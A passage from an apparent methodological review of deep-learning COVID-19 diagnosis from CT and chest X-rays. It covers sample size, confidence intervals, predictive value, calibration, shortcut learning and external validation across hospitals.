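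A learning curve shows performance at several training sizes, which is more informative than a comparison of two. The largest clear example comes from chest X-rays. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) trained a network on groups of 100 to 6,000 patients. The AUC improved considerably up to 800 patients and only slightly after that. The researchers fitted the results up to 2,000 patients with the formula

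AUC = a × N^k + b

where N is the number of patients, b is the ceiling, and a and k are negative. The curve correctly predicted the AUC at 6,000 patients. In other computer vision tasks, k typically lies between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.35, halving the distance to the ceiling takes about seven times as many patients. At −0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as many, so a group on that kind of curve should look for better data or a better method instead.

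CT studies give less consistent answers. In *Effects of deep learning on radiologists' and radiology residents' performance*, a study of oesophageal cancer, the gains from adding training patients became less obvious above 150. Zhao and colleagues' COVID-19 network was still gaining accuracy beyond 1,000 images per class, but they tested it on images from the same collections they had trained it on. In *Generalizability assessment of COVID-19 3D CT data for deep learning-based disease detection*, Fallahpoor, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) divided two datasets of whole scans into fifths and concluded that 80% of each was enough to train a network fully. They had reserved the other 20% for testing, so they had no larger training set to compare.

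The number of patients needed depends on the task, the network and how varied the patients are. A research group can estimate it by training on a quarter, half and all of its patients, repeating this several times with different random selections. If performance is still clearly rising when the group uses all of its patients, more would help.

### How many independent cases a test set contains

Slices from one patient are not independent, but they are not perfect copies either. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) explains a correction by the statistician Kish for this kind of data. If n slices come from patients with an average of m slices each, and ρ is the correlation between slices from the same patient, the effective number of independent cases is

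n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0 every slice counts in full, and at ρ = 1 each patient counts once. The São Paulo collection has 2,482 slices from 120 patients, or 20.7 slices per patient. If ρ is 0.8, an assumed value, the effective number is

2,482 / (1 + 19.7 × 0.8) ≈ 148

The standard error, which measures how much a result is likely to vary by chance, is then about four times as large as it would be if the slices were independent. Adding slices from the same patients hardly helps. With 1,000 slices from each of the 120 patients, the effective sample size would still be just under 150.

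Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend a stricter count, treating 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people. Kish's formula would give 48 if the correlation between segments from the same person were 0.6. The stricter count is safer when nobody has measured the correlation, as is usual with CT slices.

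### An interval around the accuracy

Suppose a network correctly classifies 36 of 40 test patients. Its accuracy is 90%, but another 40 patients from the same hospital would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For an observed proportion p in n patients, the Wilson interval is

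(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 40, it runs from 77% to 96%. This network could be excellent, or it could be wrong for almost one patient in four.

The simpler Wald interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 81% to 99%, but the lower limit is too optimistic. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared interval methods using 19 trained models on each of 12 classification tasks. They modelled each network's outputs, drew thousands of artificial test sets and counted how often each interval contained the true value. For accuracy in small samples, Wilson intervals were the most reliable, Wald intervals did poorly, and "exact" Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. With more than about 25 test cases, bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling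 the test data, were nearly as good as Wilson's.

The number of cases matters more than the choice between good methods. André and colleagues found that a classification study typically needs about 250 test cases for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many patients. For the AUC, even 1,000 cases were typically not enough to bring the width down to 0.05.

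Sensitivity and specificity need separate confidence intervals because each is calculated from only part of the test set. Yang and colleagues' final accuracy of 89% on 341 images has an interval of 85% to 92% if the images are treated as independent. But if a network correctly diagnosed all four infected patients in that test set, the interval for its patient-level sensitivity would be 51% to 100%.

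When a test set has several images per patient, the confidence interval has to account for the correlation between them. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography*, a 2026 study of breast imaging, used a patient-cluster bootstrap. This method draws patients at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test set, and keeps all the images of each one. It then calculates the AUC and repeats the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results can serve as the interval. Drawing images individually would separate those from the same patient and give a falsely narrow interval. The same error affects comparisons between networks. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) cites work showing that tests for a difference in AUC give false positives too often when they ignore the correlation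 within patients.

Small test sets also hide real differences between models. *Development and multicentric external validation of a prognostic COVID-19 severity model* compared two models that predict severe illness from CT. One model's AUC was 0.06 higher than the other's, both in a group of 1,318 patients and in a group of 35 with the omicron variant. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good, was about 0.00001 in the large group and 0.61 in the small one, where only six patients became severely ill.

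Researchers sometimes report the spread between rounds of cross-validation instead of a confidence interval. Baygin and colleagues warn against treating that spread as a confidence interval, because the rounds share most of their training data and so are not independent. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025), more than half of the papers at MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, reported no uncertainty. Even among the 37 deep-learning papers on COVID-19 imaging that the PROBAST reviewers had selected for adequate documentation, 23 gave no confidence intervals.

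### What a positive result means

Doctors need to know how likely a patient with a positive result is to have COVID-19. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of tested people who are infected:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a network with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, half of them infected, it detects 450 infections and wrongly flags 50 uninfected patients, so 90% of its positive results are correct. If 5% are infected, it detects 45 of the 50 infections but wrongly flags 95 of the 950 uninfected patients, so only 45 of its 140 positive results (32%) are correct. Negative results remain reliable, with 855 of 860 correct.

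Both situations occur in practice. In STOIC, 60% of patients had a positive RT-PCR, according to Grand Challenge, which would give this network a predictive value of 93%. Those patients came to French hospitals at the height of the first wave. A network with the same sensitivity and specificity would be much less useful for routine screening a few months later. A paper that reports only accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't show how the predictive value changes with prevalence, so readers should recalculate it for the prevalence they expect.

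Specificity may change too, for example when an influenza season brings in more uninfected patients with opacities.

### Fixing the cut-off and checking the probabilities

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off for a positive result. If researchers choose the cut-off after seeing the test results, they can fit it to chance patterns in that test set. For example, a network that scores patients at random has a true accuracy of 50%. If researchers test it on 10 infected and 10 uninfected patients, try every cut-off and report the best accuracy, they will get 62% on average. With 100 patients in each group, they will still get 54%.

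The remedy is to choose the cut-off on the validation data and keep it fixed for the test set. *Effects of deep learning on radiologists' and radiology residents' performance* did this with a cut-off of 0.189, which gave the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on the validation data. The index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but a hospital that uses CT to decide who needs isolation may prefer to set a minimum sensitivity, say 95%, and accept whatever specificity follows. Most of the COVID-19 diagnosis papers in the PROBAST review did not state their cut-off, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers fixed it in advance.

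A network is well calibrated if its scores match the observed infection rates, so that about 80 of every 100 patients with a score near 0.8 are infected. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but turn a 90% risk into 9%. To check calibration, researchers group patients by score and compare the average score in each group with the share who were infected. Each group needs many patients, because five are too few to distinguish a 60% risk from an 80% risk.

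Even a well-calibrated network becomes miscalibrated when prevalence changes. If the network learned from equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. In a hospital where 5% of patients are infected, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 9/19 and the probability is 32%. This correction assumes that scans of infected patients look the same in the hospital as in the training data, and that scans of uninfected patients do too, so the hospital should check it against some of its own patients.

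### Remedies for small datasets

Several methods are meant to improve results when there are few patients. The table shows the gains researchers measured when training on COVID-CT. Each row compares the same network with and without the method.

| Method | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Change in correct test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung outline, 118 positive training images | 57.8% | 73.3% | +53 of 341 |
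| Lung outline, 349 positive training images | 79.5% | 85.0% | +19 of 341 |
| Self-supervised training, Yang and colleagues | 87.1% | 89.1% | +7 of 341 |
| Self-supervised training, Ewen and Khan | 78.8% | 86.2% | +15 of 203 |
| Pooling with COVID-Seg | 79.5% | 74.5% | −17 of 341 |

The lung outline helped most when data were scarcest, which makes sense because the network then doesn't have to learn where to look. However, someone must mark lungs to train the program that produces the outlines.

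Self-supervised training first trains the network on a task that needs no diagnosis. Yang and colleagues altered each CT image in various ways and trained the network to recognise whether two altered images came from the same original. Their gain of seven images on a test set of 24 patients is too small to mean much.

Ewen and Khan (2020), in *Targeted Self Supervision for Classification on a Small COVID-19 CT Scan Dataset*, used a simpler task. They mirrored every image and trained the network to tell mirrored images from normal ones, which required it to learn something about chest anatomy. Accuracy rose in all eight experiments with the method. The intervals for the best DenseNet-169 result (81–91%) and its baseline (73–84%) overlap, but the difference could still be real. Both versions classified the same images, so an image-by-image comparison would be more sensitive.

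The pattern across experiments is erratic, though. With InceptionV3, accuracy was highest (86.2%) when Ewen and Khan used half of the images for the practice task, and fell to 84.7% when they used all of them. They suggest that the first half may have contained especially useful images, but the difference is only three test images, so chance could explain it. They had also merged the validation set into the training set, and they kept the version of each network with the highest accuracy but don't say which images they measured it on. If they used the test images, all of the accuracies are somewhat too high.

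The evidence for augmentation is weaker than its popularity suggests. Yang and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the training images and varied their brightness and contrast in every run, while Ewen and Khan used no augmentation, so neither experiment measures its effect. *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection*, a 2025 review, reports success in correcting class imbalance by combining flips and rotations with synthetic images, but gives no figure. The synthetic images come from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained on the same few patients as the classifier, so it can vary the appearance of their scans but has no information about forms of the disease that none of them had.

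Pooling datasets is the only one of these remedies that adds real patients, and its results are mixed. Adding COVID-Seg lowered the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' basic network. Fallahpoor and colleagues had better results with whole scans. They trained a network on 80% of each of their two main datasets, Iranmehr and Moscow, and its accuracy on held-out scans was 91% for Iranmehr and 83% for Moscow. An existing network retrained on the Iranmehr scans reached only 83% on the Iranmehr test set. They also found that fine-tuning on 40% of a second dataset helped a network classify scans from a third.

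Pooling datasets works best when every source supplies both infected and uninfected patients, because otherwise a larger sample only makes the link between source and label easier to learn. Pooling also uses up datasets that could be independent tests, such as the collections from different countries on which Nguyen and colleagues evaluated their networks.

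## Checking whether the network relies on shortcuts

A network can score well on a patient-level test without recognising pneumonia. If all the infected patients in a dataset come from one hospital and all the controls from another, the network can separate the groups by differences in how the hospitals' images look, whichever patients the researchers hold back for testing.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In medical imaging, the rule usually relies on a feature that accompanies the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the disease, such as the lettering that one hospital prints on its images.

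### Why training favours shortcuts

Training changes the weights to reduce the penalty for wrong predictions. This penalty depends only on the prediction and the label, so training reinforces any feature that separates the classes, whether or not it relates to the disease. According to research summarised in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn the easier features when those are enough to classify the training images. Shortcuts are often easier to learn because they look much the same in every image from the same source, while pneumonia ranges from a faint haze to a dense white patch.

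An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a tiny network has two features, each with the value +1 or −1. The hospital feature is +1 for every infected patient and −1 for every control. The opacity feature matches the diagnosis in 80% of patients. Both weights start at zero, so every patient gets a probability of 0.5. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to

0.5 × (share of patients where the feature matches the label − share where it does not)

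This is 0.5 for the hospital feature and 0.3 for the opacity feature. As the hospital weight grows, the network classifies nearly all the training patients correctly, so the penalty shrinks and does little to raise the opacity weight. With more training, the opacity weight levels off at about 0.7 while the hospital weight keeps growing. When the hospital weight reaches 3, an infected patient with a visible opacity who goes to the other hospital gets a score of −3 + 0.7 = −2.3, or an infection probability of about 9%.

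A patient-level split doesn't show whether the network relies on features that identify the hospital, because the test patients come from the same two hospitals as the training patients and those features predict their labels too. The COVID-CT test set has this weakness because its positives and negatives come from different collections.

Even an imperfect link between source and label can raise a classifier's AUC. Suppose two hospitals each supply half of the images, and 40% of patients at the first have pneumonia but only 5% at the second. About 89% of the pneumonia cases then come from the first hospital, compared with 39% of the controls. A program that ranked every patient from the first hospital above every patient from the second, and guessed at random within each hospital, would have an AUC of 0.75.

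### What can reveal the source of a CT scan

CT scans contain many traces of where and how a hospital made them. The last column of the table shows whether each trace remains after researchers blank out everything except the lungs.

| Property | What it changes in the image | Remains in the lungs? |
|---|---|---|
| Bit depth and file format | Number of grey levels, compression marks | Yes |
| Reconstruction kernel | Sharpness, noise and HU values | Yes |
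| Slice thickness | Blurring, noise and HU values | Yes |
| Contrast agent | Brightness of the heart and blood vessels | Yes, in the lung's vessels |
| Field of view | Size of the chest in the picture | Yes, as lung size |
| Scanner table | A curved line under the patient's back | No |
| Age | Bones, heart size, condition of the lungs | Partly |

Public collections differ in ways that a network can use as shortcuts. COVID-CTset contains 16-bit files, while COVID-CT contains ordinary pictures. If a group takes its positives from one and its negatives from the other, the network can separate the classes perfectly by the source of each image. Converting both collections to the same format does not restore the grey levels lost in the COVID-CT pictures.

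The scanner table, which Gunraj and colleagues' early networks wrongly relied on, is easy to erase from the images. Reconstruction kernel and slice thickness are harder to correct for because they alter the same lung texture that a network needs to recognise ground-glass opacity.

### Evidence from CT images

The best-documented case on CT involves the COVID-CT dataset. Pham (2020) reported an average accuracy of 96.2% with DenseNet-201, a network pretrained on photographs, using a random 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing. Altaf, Islam and Akhtar (2021), in *Resetting the baseline*, repeated the experiment with Pham's settings but sorted the images by file name and held out one consecutive fifth at a time. Images with similar names usually come from the same source, so this kept most images from each source together. DenseNet-201's accuracy fell to 75.9%, and all 14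 networks they tried lost between 14 and 26 percentage points.

They also asked someone with no medical training, who did not know the pictures were CT images, to match some test images to the most similar unlabelled training images. The matches came from the correct class and were similar in contrast, cropping and the part of the chest shown, none of which is a sign of COVID-19.

In another experiment, the 14 networks reached accuracies of 84–95% when every test image had a lookalike in the training data, and 74–83% when only half did. DenseNet-201's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 82.7%. If it did equally well on test images with lookalikes both times, it classified about 72% of those without lookalikes correctly. Its sensitivity fell from 92.5% to 70.8% while its specificity rose slightly, so most of its additional errors were missed infections.

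The experiment doesn't separate shortcuts from patient leakage. Some lookalikes probably show the same patient, although COVID-CT has few images per infected patient. The unfamiliar images may also have been harder to diagnose. Even so, the person who matched the pictures didn't need to recognise patients or disease, so the visual style of each source probably caused much of the drop.

### Evidence from chest X-rays

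Most of the direct evidence comes from chest X-rays, including all the experiments below in which researchers covered the lungs or trained a network to identify each image's source. X-rays contain some shortcuts that are rare on CT, such as letters marking the patient's left or right side, and lack others, such as slice thickness. The size of the effect on X-rays is therefore a poor guide to its size on CT, but researchers often assembled X-ray and CT datasets in the same way.

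One of the first warnings came before the pandemic, when Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two institutions and found that the networks did not transfer well to a third (described in Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*). They also resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, which removes the kind of advantage calculated in the two-hospital example above.

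DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested for shortcuts in COVID-19 classification with two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The second had 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others, all from the Valencia region of Spain. They split each dataset by patient and trained a DenseNet-121 on it.

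Both networks had an AUC of at least 0.99 on held-out patients from the dataset they were trained on. On the other dataset, the AUC was 0.76 for one network and 0.70 for the other, so they lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

The group checked for explanations other than shortcuts for the loss in performance. Simpler models showed the same gap. Another possible explanation was that published images show obvious pneumonia, while some Spanish patients, who were labelled by laboratory tests, had clear lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

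### Covering the lungs

The simplest test for a shortcut is to hide the diseased area and check whether a network can still classify the images. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) took X-rays from four public datasets, one of which supplied all the COVID-19 images. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, and put a black square 300 pixels wide over the centre, hiding most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an early CNN, to identify which dataset each image came from.

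The AUC was between 0.93 and 0.999 for every pair of datasets. Equalizing the contrast and cropping the images to similar shapes lowered the minimum only to 0.92. Despite the high AUC, with the largest square the network correctly identified the source of only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images.

Maguolo and Nanni kept the lungs hidden and trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, each time leaving out one control dataset for testing. The AUC should be near 0.5, since almost nothing about the disease is visible, but the AUCs were 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36. The lowest came from a dataset of children's X-rays, which the network rated as more likely to be COVID-19 than the real COVID-19 images. Images from an unfamiliar source can therefore bias a network either toward or away from a COVID-19 diagnosis.

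Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, applied a similar test to networks trained on uncovered images. They put a black box over the lungs in the test images. As a control, they put a black box at a random position instead, because any large black box is unfamiliar to the network and might reduce its accuracy. They also tested the networks on three external datasets. The dataset for training and internal testing contained 184 COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and 5,000 other X-rays from another, and they used about a third of it for training.

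| Network and starting point | AUC, same sources | AUC, random box | AUC, lungs covered | AUC, external datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.51–0.55 |
| ResNet, photographs | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.68 |
| DenseNet-121, photographs | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.57–0.72 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumonia X-rays | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.67–0.76 |
| DenseNet-121, X-rays including COVID-19 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.77–0.83 |
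| Small four-layer CNN | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51–0.61 |

DarkCovidNet, a published COVID-19 design, scored perfectly on data from its own sources but close to chance on all three external datasets. Four of the six networks had an AUC of at least 0.76 with the lungs covered, so features outside the lungs were enough to produce most of their performance.

A low score with the lungs covered is harder to interpret, because a network that has learned almost nothing also scores low. The DenseNet pretrained on pneumonia X-rays fell to 0.45 with the lungs covered, but it had reached only 0.63 on uncovered images. The two scores therefore need to be read together.

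CT developers can run the same test more precisely by using a lung mask to blank out the lungs on every slice. The rest of the image could still indicate illness, for example through fluid around the lungs or a breathing tube. A stricter version would keep only the air and table outside the body. These regions contain no sign of pneumonia, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 would suggest that the network is using differences between the sources of the scans. Neither version can detect a shortcut that exists only in the lung texture.

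### Predicting the source

A second network trained to identify the hospital or dataset from the scan can reveal differences in lung texture between sources. This test requires a record of where each scan came from, which CC-CCII, for example, does not provide. A high score proves only that the scans contain information about their source. If every hospital supplied the same proportion of infected patients, identifying the hospital would not help with diagnosis.

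*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* trains and checks separate networks to detect particular shortcuts, then applies them to a dataset's positive and negative images. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separated the two classes in COVIDx, a public X-ray dataset, but were absent from three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method finds only the shortcuts that its developers thought to look for.

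### Scans from before the pandemic

Developers can also run a trained network on scans taken before the virus existed. Every positive result must then be a false alarm. The test is harder when the patients had influenza or bacterial pneumonia than when their lungs were healthy.

Testing a network on pre-pandemic scans can miss a shortcut if the training controls were also pre-pandemic. A network that had learned to recognise older equipment would label every old scan negative and appear to have excellent specificity. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a radiologist who separates the classes by checking the year of the image. The test is therefore most useful when the old scans come from a hospital that supplied infected patients for training, and when the training controls include people scanned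 during the pandemic. It cannot measure sensitivity, because none of the patients has COVID-19.

### Saliency maps and edited images

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which gives pixel i the importance

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here x is the image, x′ is a reference image without COVID-19, and f is the network's output. The derivative measures how much the output responds to a small change in the pixel. The method calculates this derivative at points between x′ and x and averages over many reference images.

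Their maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers (the letters showing left or right), arrows, the image's edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To test whether the side markers mattered, the group swapped them between one COVID-19 X-ray and one control. The control's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. The COVID-19 image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker alone did not decide that diagnosis. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had a much smaller effect.

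Editing an image can directly test whether the network relies on a suspected shortcut, which a saliency map cannot do. On CT, a developer could paste in another scanner's table, or smooth the slices to imitate a softer reconstruction kernel, and measure how much the predictions change. The edits should preserve signs of disease, including faint haze, which heavy smoothing can erase.

On CT, a saliency map can highlight the lungs even when the network is using the noise pattern of the reconstruction kernel there rather than the opacity. Some maps are also coarse. Grad-CAM, a popular method, usually works from the last convolutional layer, which for a ResNet-50 with a 224-pixel input is a 7 × 7 grid. On a slice 350 mm wide, each cell is 5 cm wide.

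Ben Ahmed and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to their adapted network but could not tell from the maps whether it relied on the lungs. Haynes and colleagues cite research in which some networks with plausible maps transferred poorly, while others with less plausible maps transferred well. A map that highlights the lungs is only weak evidence that the network will work elsewhere, though highlighting the scanner table is good evidence of a problem.

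Even an external test can miss a shortcut that two hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If infected patients in both places were more often men, or more often too ill to stand for the usual X-ray, a network could rely on these cues and still do well on the external test.

### Removing everything except the lungs

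Lung segmentation is the most obvious remedy for shortcuts, but it doesn't remove enough of them. Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped their X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs, which removed most of the lettering. They trained a ResNet-50 on COVID-19 and pneumonia images from six sources. It reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out images from the same sources, which they considered suspiciously high given how difficult the diagnosis is for radiologists.

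A network trained with one source per class, using German COVID-19 images and American pneumonia images, had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources.

A rectangular crop still includes the heart and ribs, so a closer outline might work better. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) outlined the lungs on X-rays and removed everything else. The outlines had a Dice coefficient of 0.982 (a measure of overlap, where 1 is perfect). When the COVID-19 images used for testing came from a different database, the AUC was 0.90 and the F1 score was 0.74. They concluded that a strong bias from the different sources remained even after segmentation.

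For CT, segmentation is still worth using because it removes the scanner table and helped Yang and colleagues' network on a small dataset. But it does not change the kernel, slice thickness or file format, as the table of CT properties shows.

### Taking both classes from the same place

Taking images of both classes from the same hospitals, scanners and months would remove the link between source and label, but researchers have mostly tested datasets that are only partly matched. In DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, both classes came from one region, but the controls came from a single hospital and the COVID-19 patients from several, and the two classes were imaged in different years. The network trained on it still performed poorly on the study's other dataset.

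Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained on data from the same region. The AUC on images from the training sources was 0.96, compared with 1.00 for the German and American pair. On images from other sources it was 0.63, compared with 0.38. The closer match improved performance on other sources, but an AUC of 0.63 is still poor.

In an interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that each institution supply both COVID-19 and control images, and that clinicians help identify possible confounders. Adding more images of the same kind does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which describes software for finding problems in a dataset before training. Matching COVID-19 and control images on known differences, such as age and scanner, does not remove differences that nobody recorded.

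Adapting a network to a new hospital can improve its accuracy while leaving it reliant on shortcuts. Ben Ahmed and colleagues continued training their network on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from California, and its accuracy on those two sources improved. But each source again supplied only one class, so the network may have learned a new shortcut.

### Starting from related images

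A network pretrained on photographs learns general filters for edges and textures, which detect shortcuts as readily as disease. Pretraining on chest images could teach it features of lung disease before it is trained on the confounded data.

Jabbour and colleagues tested for shortcuts using 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. They showed that networks could predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.96, and age with an AUC above 0.90. They then selected training data in which most patients with heart failure were over 63. A network trained on these data in the ordinary way reached an AUC of 0.66 on test data without this link between age and heart failure.

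To fix this, they first trained the network on pneumonia, using data without the age difference, then froze all the layers except the last and trained that one on heart failure. The AUC rose to 0.84, though the 95% intervals before and after (0.54–0.77 and 0.73–0.92) overlap slightly. The method works because the frozen layers cannot learn new age-related features from the skewed data, although the last layer can still use any that are already there. It needs a related task with unskewed data, which was available here because doctors had assessed the same patients for several conditions.

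Haynes and colleagues found a similar pattern for COVID-19. On two of the three external datasets, the DenseNet pretrained on pneumonia X-rays reached AUCs of 0.76 and 0.74, while the one pretrained only on photographs reached 0.57 on both. On the third, the DenseNet pretrained on X-rays did slightly worse. The most successful DenseNet had already trained on more than 3,000 COVID-19 images from a private collection, so some of its advantage came from better COVID-19 data rather than the pretraining method.

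### Marking the disease in the images

Radiologists can also show the network where the disease is. For *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), Luo, Chen and colleagues collected 34,501 chest X-rays with labels for nine conditions and boxes drawn around the abnormal areas. They trained one network, CheXNet, on the labels alone and another, CheXDet, on the boxes.

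CheXNet and CheXDet both did about as well as radiologists on X-rays from the original hospital. For fractures, CheXNet had an AUC of 0.93 there but only 0.51 and 0.55 on two external datasets, while CheXDet reached 0.67 and 0.78 on the same two. CheXDet was also much better at locating disease. On the original hospital's images, it scored 0.87 for locating collapsed lungs (1 is perfect), compared with 0.13 for CheXNet.

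The boxes may not explain the whole difference. CheXDet also used a newer type of network and larger images, 768 pixels wide instead of 512. The location scores favour CheXDet too, because the researchers had to derive CheXNet's boxes from Grad-CAM maps. Still, CheXNet's AUC fell from 0.93 on internal data to 0.51 on external data, which suggests that training on labels alone let it rely on something other than fractures.

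The main obstacle is the work that annotation takes. Two radiologists annotated each X-ray, and a more senior one settled disagreements about the boxes. CT scans are harder to annotate because each has hundreds of slices, and ground-glass opacity often has no clear edge. Marking infected slices, as Afshar and colleagues did for 54 scans, takes less work but doesn't give the network the location of the infection within each slice.

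### Shortcuts in a newer type of model

Pretraining on more images does not guarantee that a model avoids shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examines MedCLIP, which combines an image network with a language network and learns from chest X-rays and medical text. The study checks the image network, a ResNet-50, for shortcuts in detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a network can learn to recognise the drain and miss untreated patients. The paper cites an earlier study in which a DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without.

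Pedersen and colleagues froze MedCLIP's image network and attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. Each probe predicted the disease from the features at its depth, so they could follow how the prediction developed. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier study.

The model's confidence in positive cases rose sharply in the last few blocks of layers, and its predictions were more confident for negative cases with a drain than for those without one. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, a localised mark affected the later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected the earlier ones. The researchers consider their results consistent with reliance on drains. The evidence is indirect, because a network that recognised the collapsed lung itself could also become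 more confident in its later layers.

They also checked whether the model relied on scanner type in a second dataset, but only four test images from one manufacturer's machines showed a collapsed lung, too few to support a conclusion. Some labels were also wrong. A program had marked which control images contained drains, and when the researchers checked five that it had labelled as having none, three contained one. Such errors could make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

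The final probes were also poorly calibrated and overconfident on all three classification tasks, despite AUCs between 0.84 and 0.91. None of the tasks involved COVID-19 or CT, so the experiment does not measure how often such models use shortcuts on CT scans.

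## Testing on scans from other hospitals and countries

A network trained without data leakage or any known shortcut can still fail on scans from another hospital. For example, it may learn real signs of pneumonia from thin, sharp slices but miss the same signs in thick, smooth ones. The only direct way to check for this is external validation, which tests the network on scans from hospitals that weren't the source of its training data.

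A domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A new hospital usually differs in several ways at once. It has different scanners, its patients may be at a different stage of the illness, its uninfected patients may have different diseases, and it may define a case of COVID-19 differently. The share of infected patients also changes, but this alone does not affect the AUC. An AUC near 0.5 at a new hospital is therefore a failure that moving the cut-off cannot fix.

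### Nine networks and four countries

Nguyen and colleagues trained nine copies of one 3D network on different combinations of four datasets: one from their own hospital in Texas, CC-CCII from China, COVID-CTset from Iran and MosMedData from Russia. The network reduced a block of 128 slices to 8,192 features, then used four more layers to classify it as positive or negative. Each copy trained for 250,000 steps, which took about five days.

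The group divided each dataset into 72% for training, 8% for validation and 20% for testing. For COVID-CTset, the three parts add up to 360 uninfected patients, although the dataset has only 282. The group may have counted some patients twice, and possibly put them in more than one part.

Three networks trained on one dataset each, and the other six trained on mixtures of datasets. No network trained on MosMedData alone, because it has no confirmed negatives. The table shows how the networks performed on test scans from datasets used in their training.

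| Dataset | Test scans, infected / uninfected | Accuracy, trained on this dataset alone | Accuracy from calling every scan negative | AUC, trained on this dataset alone | Best AUC after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 20 / 48 | 87% | 71% | 0.826 | 0.937, with Iran |
| China | 312 / 540 | 97% | 63% | 0.988 | 0.989, with Texas and Iran |
| Iran | 57 / 214 | 86% | 79% | 0.873 | 0.926, with Texas |

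The three networks that were each trained on a single dataset had AUCs between 0.405 and 0.570 on the datasets not used in their training. The lowest accuracy was 38%, when the network trained on Iranian scans classified the Texas patients.

Training on pooled datasets improved results only on the datasets in the pool. On a dataset left out of training, the pooled networks had AUCs between 0.380 and 0.540, no better than the single-dataset networks. The network trained on Texas and Iran together classified 90% of the Texas scans and 94% of the Iranian scans correctly. It classified 53% of the Chinese scans correctly, ten points lower than if it had called every scan negative.

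The size of the gains from pooling is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues give the first Texas AUC as 0.826 ± 0.024, but the ± figure comes from rerunning the network with random parts switched off, which doesn't measure the effect of having only 20 infected test patients. The usual formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives about 0.06.

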